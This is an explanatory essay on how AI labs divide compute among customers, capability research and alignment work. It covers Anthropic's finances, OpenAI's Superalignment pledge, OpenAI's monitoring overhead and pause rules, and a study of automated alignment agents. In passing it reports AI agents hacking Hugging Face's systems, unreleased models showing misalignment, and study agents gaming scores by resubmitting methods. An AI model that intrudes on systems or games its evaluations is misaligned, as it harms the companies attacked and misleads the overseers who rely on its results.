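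Anthropic's accounts suggest that customers don't automatically get compute ahead of research. In the first half of 2026, each dollar the company spent on serving customers brought in nearly $7 of revenue. If it had moved a tenth of its research compute to customers and earned the same return, it would have taken in about $4 billion more in those six months. The real gain would probably have been smaller, since the customers still waiting may have been less willing to pay and some of the chips may have been unsuitable for serving them. Still, the company said it had unmet demand and kept most of its compute for itself.

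The usual reply to the worry is that customers pay for later research, though this was barely true of Anthropic in early 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, serving, partner fees and marketing used up 98 per cent of its revenue in the first half of that year. The remaining $23 million or so covered little of the at least $1.2 billion of compute for training, research and internal use, so investors had to pay for nearly all of it. A year later, the same costs left 66 per cent of revenue, or about $10.7 billion. That was more than enough to pay for the estimated $5.93 billion of compute, but not for salaries and all other expenses as well.

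However, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and was still short of compute, so another billion dollars from customers would not have bought many more chips that month. Labs order chips 12 to 18 months ahead, so revenue from 2026 mostly helps research in 2027 and 2028. A lab that expected to build superintelligence before then would have good reason to give up the revenue and use its chips for research immediately, as Patel expects labs to do.

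But a lab also needs customers to persuade suppliers and investors that it can pay. By early November, Anthropic had signed purchase and lease commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Its cash would cover about 15 per cent of that. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months of the end of September. A year of compute at the third quarter's rate would cost about $39 billion, so Anthropic has already promised to spend much more than it does now. It can't keep spending at that level for long without much higher revenue or more money from investors.

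Anthropic's share sale shows how serving customers and doing research are connected. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $59 billion at the midpoint. A day later, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 956 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $79.4 billion before fees. That is enough to pay for two years of compute at the third quarter's rate. Investors would probably not have paid so much for a research lab with no customers.

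Anthropic has also agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia GPUs from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a deal that lasts into 2029. At full delivery, which Tom's Hardware expected in December 2026, the deal costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. That is almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter, although that figure may already include some of the SpaceXAI capacity. If a chip shortage is the only thing keeping an Anthropic model from the public, the model should get at least a limited release as these chips come into use.

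The suppliers' behaviour is also evidence. Google and SpaceXAI both develop their own AI models and compete with Anthropic. If either had an AGI that it lacked the chips to run, it would be strange for it to rent so many of them to a rival. But Google owns part of Anthropic and can't easily withdraw from its deal, so it could have signed before it knew what it would need. That explanation will be weaker for SpaceXAI from early 2027, when either side will be able to end its deal on 90 days' notice. If SpaceXAI suddenly took back its chips, it might have found a new use for them, but a dispute over price or a better offer could also explain the decision.

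Anthropic could also end up with too much capacity. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) notes that late chips would leave customers unserved, while chips that arrived before demand would leave Anthropic paying for idle computers. Reuters reported, in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*, that about 80 per cent of the commitments in an earlier draft of the prospectus were non-cancelable or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. Demand could fall quickly, because many customers have no long-term contract and, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

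If Anthropic had spare computing capacity, a model that had been too expensive to offer would become attractive to sell. The company would already have paid for the chips, so selling access even at a low price would be better than leaving them idle. If it still kept a strong model from customers, its reason would have to be something other than a shortage of compute.

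## How much compute goes to alignment research

Anthropic used an estimated $5.93 billion of compute for training, research and its own work in the first half of 2026. That figure includes alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as intended and accept human oversight, but the estimate doesn't separate it from research that makes models more capable. A lab might leave a model unreleased because alignment research takes chips that the finished model needs, or because alignment research gets too few chips to make the model safe enough to release.

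### Cheap and expensive alignment work

A lot of alignment research needs more thought than compute. A researcher can work on theory, design a test for dishonesty or read a model's transcripts with few or no chips. Experiments on small models are also cheap enough for people outside the labs to run.

Alignment research takes more compute when it concerns the largest models. To check whether a safety test works, researchers may deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether the test detects it. Training the earlier example model, with 1 trillion active parameters, on another 100 million tokens would take about one 500,000th of the compute of its original training run. But to find out whether pretraining caused a fault, researchers may have to repeat it, which at full size takes as much compute as it did the first time.

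Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, can strain storage more than processing. The example model could process a billion tokens using about 1/150,000 of its training compute. If it had 100 layers that each produced 10,000 numbers per token, storing all those numbers at two bytes each would take 2 million gigabytes. Researchers may then train another program to find patterns in the stored numbers, which takes more compute.

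The compute needed for monitoring grows with the number of agents a lab runs. Automated researchers (AI agents that run alignment experiments) can use as many chips as the lab gives them.

OpenAI says some alignment research depends on frontier models and "significant compute", which independent researchers often lack. It gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute for outside research. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent more than $7.5 million on compute and infrastructure every two hours.

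### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for alignment in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). It pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a new Superalignment team.

OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. OpenAI also planned to deliberately train misaligned models to confirm that its methods could detect them.

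The promise was loosely worded. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so that amount would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI obtained more. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, the share would be less than 7 per cent after one year and about 2 per cent after two. OpenAI also expected many other teams to contribute, and could have counted their compute towards the 20 per cent.

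Less than a year later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that share. He had spoken to about six people familiar with its work. One said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or very little until the fourth year.

The team got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but according to Kahn's sources, senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back more ambitious ideas.

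Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week that OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute," Leike wrote under his own name, whereas Kahn's sources were anonymous. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved those who remained to other work. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model, and emphasised testing models under development. Their reply came before Kahn's article, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

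Kahn's account partly supports the ChinaTalk reader's claim that research teams receive their compute budgets in advance. But managers could also allocate more chips between reviews, and they prioritized other work when the Superalignment team asked for more.

### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI published another figure of 20 per cent in August 2026, this time for monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimated that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers. The first stage inspects the model's internal activity at every token the model writes. It sends anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious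 alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the work.

OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, it requires monitoring of all inference that uses tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and did not say what share of its total compute it monitors. If it monitored half of its inference, the overhead would be 10 per cent of all its inference.

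In the same post, OpenAI says it continues to "invest aggressively in alignment research", but it gives no amount or share. Even a published share could be misleading, because some research serves both alignment and commercial goals. For example, research that stops a model from inventing facts counts as alignment and also makes the product easier to sell.

### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some alignment research. The project came from Anthropic, its fellows programme and UC Berkeley. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct ten kinds of failure in other models.

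| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
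| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Four agents surveyed the existing research, then five others worked on one failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a method, described it in a short paper and wrote the code. After a separate monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one H200, an Nvidia AI chip. An evaluator scored the result, and the agents shared what they learned before trying again. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. A method also failed if it made the small model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following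 instructions.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

improvement = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark got zero.

For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

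The experiments needed very little compute. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all runs. If each one took half an hour to train on one chip, training them all would take about 800 chip-hours, which a cluster of 60,000 similar chips could do in under a minute. The real total was higher, because some runs used larger models and the evaluations also needed compute. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, eight hours of one researcher's work cost $1,200.

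They also tried the method on a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 ways to correct an early version of Opus 4.8. With the best one, the early version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures, so it doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally safe.

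Harder failures could take far more compute to study. Chen and colleagues warn that some may appear only when agents work for days, and that observing them may take many long runs. Suppose a fault appears once in 1,000 three-day tasks. A tester would need to run about 3,000 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Testing 150 possible fixes this way would occupy all 35,000 streams of the example cluster for about 39 days. Alignment research on that scale would compete for compute with training the next model.

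### How pacing rules change the queue

Anthropic has a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help build its successors, but alignment, security and safety work is exempt. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, and Amodei wants the law to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic's rule gives alignment researchers a two-week head start in using its newest model as an assistant for safety work. The rule doesn't reserve any compute for them, so they get more only if Anthropic decides to provide it. Capability researchers can keep using their whole compute budget with the previous model.

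A longer wait would make a much bigger difference. If a lab finished a new model every six weeks, making capability researchers wait 14 days to use each one would leave them one model behind for a third of the time. A 90-day wait would usually leave them two models behind, while alignment researchers could always use the latest one.

Anthropic also decides for itself which projects count as safety work, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days. Safety work is hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. For example, a model that stops exploiting a flawed measure of success also becomes better at the task.

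OpenAI's pauses freed chips more directly. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In its post about the pause, OpenAI did not say what it did with the freed chips.

Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products had continued. In mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, according to company figures that Fortune (2026) reported in September. That suggests researchers found other uses for many of the chips, though the count doesn't show how large the experiments were or how many concerned alignment. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*,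 wrote that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety, which could mean chips, staff or both.

When OpenAI had to move research onto more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment work while many jobs involving Astra waited for those systems. That priority was for access to secure systems, so it doesn't show that alignment got more chips.

If the August pause gave customers any extra capacity, it wasn't enough for long. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because Astra was straining its capacity. OpenAI paused training again later that month.

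### Whether alignment takes a finished model's chips

Monitoring is the best evidence that safety work uses chips that could otherwise run a model. If a lab had a fixed number of chips and monitoring added 20 per cent to all its inference compute, the lab could serve only five-sixths as many requests. It could still release the model with slightly tighter usage limits.

If alignment research took as much as a fifth of Anthropic's estimated $5.93 billion in compute spending, that would be about $1.2 billion, half of what the company spent on serving paying customers in the same six months. Moving that much compute to customers could make a wide release considerably easier. But OpenAI's Superalignment team never got a fifth of the company's compute, even though OpenAI had publicly promised it, and the published work on automated researchers used very little compute.

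Safety work does slow labs down in other ways. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "delays to frontier research" and required substantial engineering work. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, accepted that higher standards could affect the pace of development. But safety work can use relatively little compute. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent more than that on compute on an average day in 2024.

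A lab may hold back a finished model while it waits for test results or new safeguards, but there is little evidence that alignment researchers are using the chips the model needs.

### Whether too little alignment compute keeps models unreleased

Leike's complaint is the strongest evidence that alignment researchers have lacked chips, but it is weak evidence that the shortage stopped any release. His team was preparing for future superintelligence, and OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o the same week he resigned.

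By 2026 alignment problems were holding models back. Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to The Next Web, and the company later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. But a shortage of compute was probably not the main obstacle to solving them. When OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold to gather "more evidence of alignment", it freed the chips meant for that run, and could have given them to alignment researchers if chips were all they needed. Anthropic also delayed pretraining and moved staff to security work, which Amodei said helped it fix more than 18,000 security issues.

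More compute also helps only if researchers can tell whether the results are right. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research includes important tasks that are hard to define and supervise. AI agents could produce a convincing case that a model is safe, with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Running more agents would also give researchers more results to check. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing failures with good benchmarks, but even their agents cheated in 2.4 per cent of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

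An earlier shortage of compute may still matter. If OpenAI had given the Superalignment team its promised compute in 2023, the company might have had better alignment methods by 2026. A lab can't make up for years of missed research by reassigning chips for a few weeks. But nobody knows whether the team's more ambitious ideas would have worked.

Compute would limit alignment research much more if a lab had AGI, because the lab could then run as many skilled AI alignment researchers as its chips allowed. This was roughly OpenAI's plan in 2023. But in August 2026 Chen and colleagues wrote that human researchers' time was still the bottleneck in correcting alignment failures, even those that benchmarks can measure. They might not have known about a system that Anthropic restricted to a small team.
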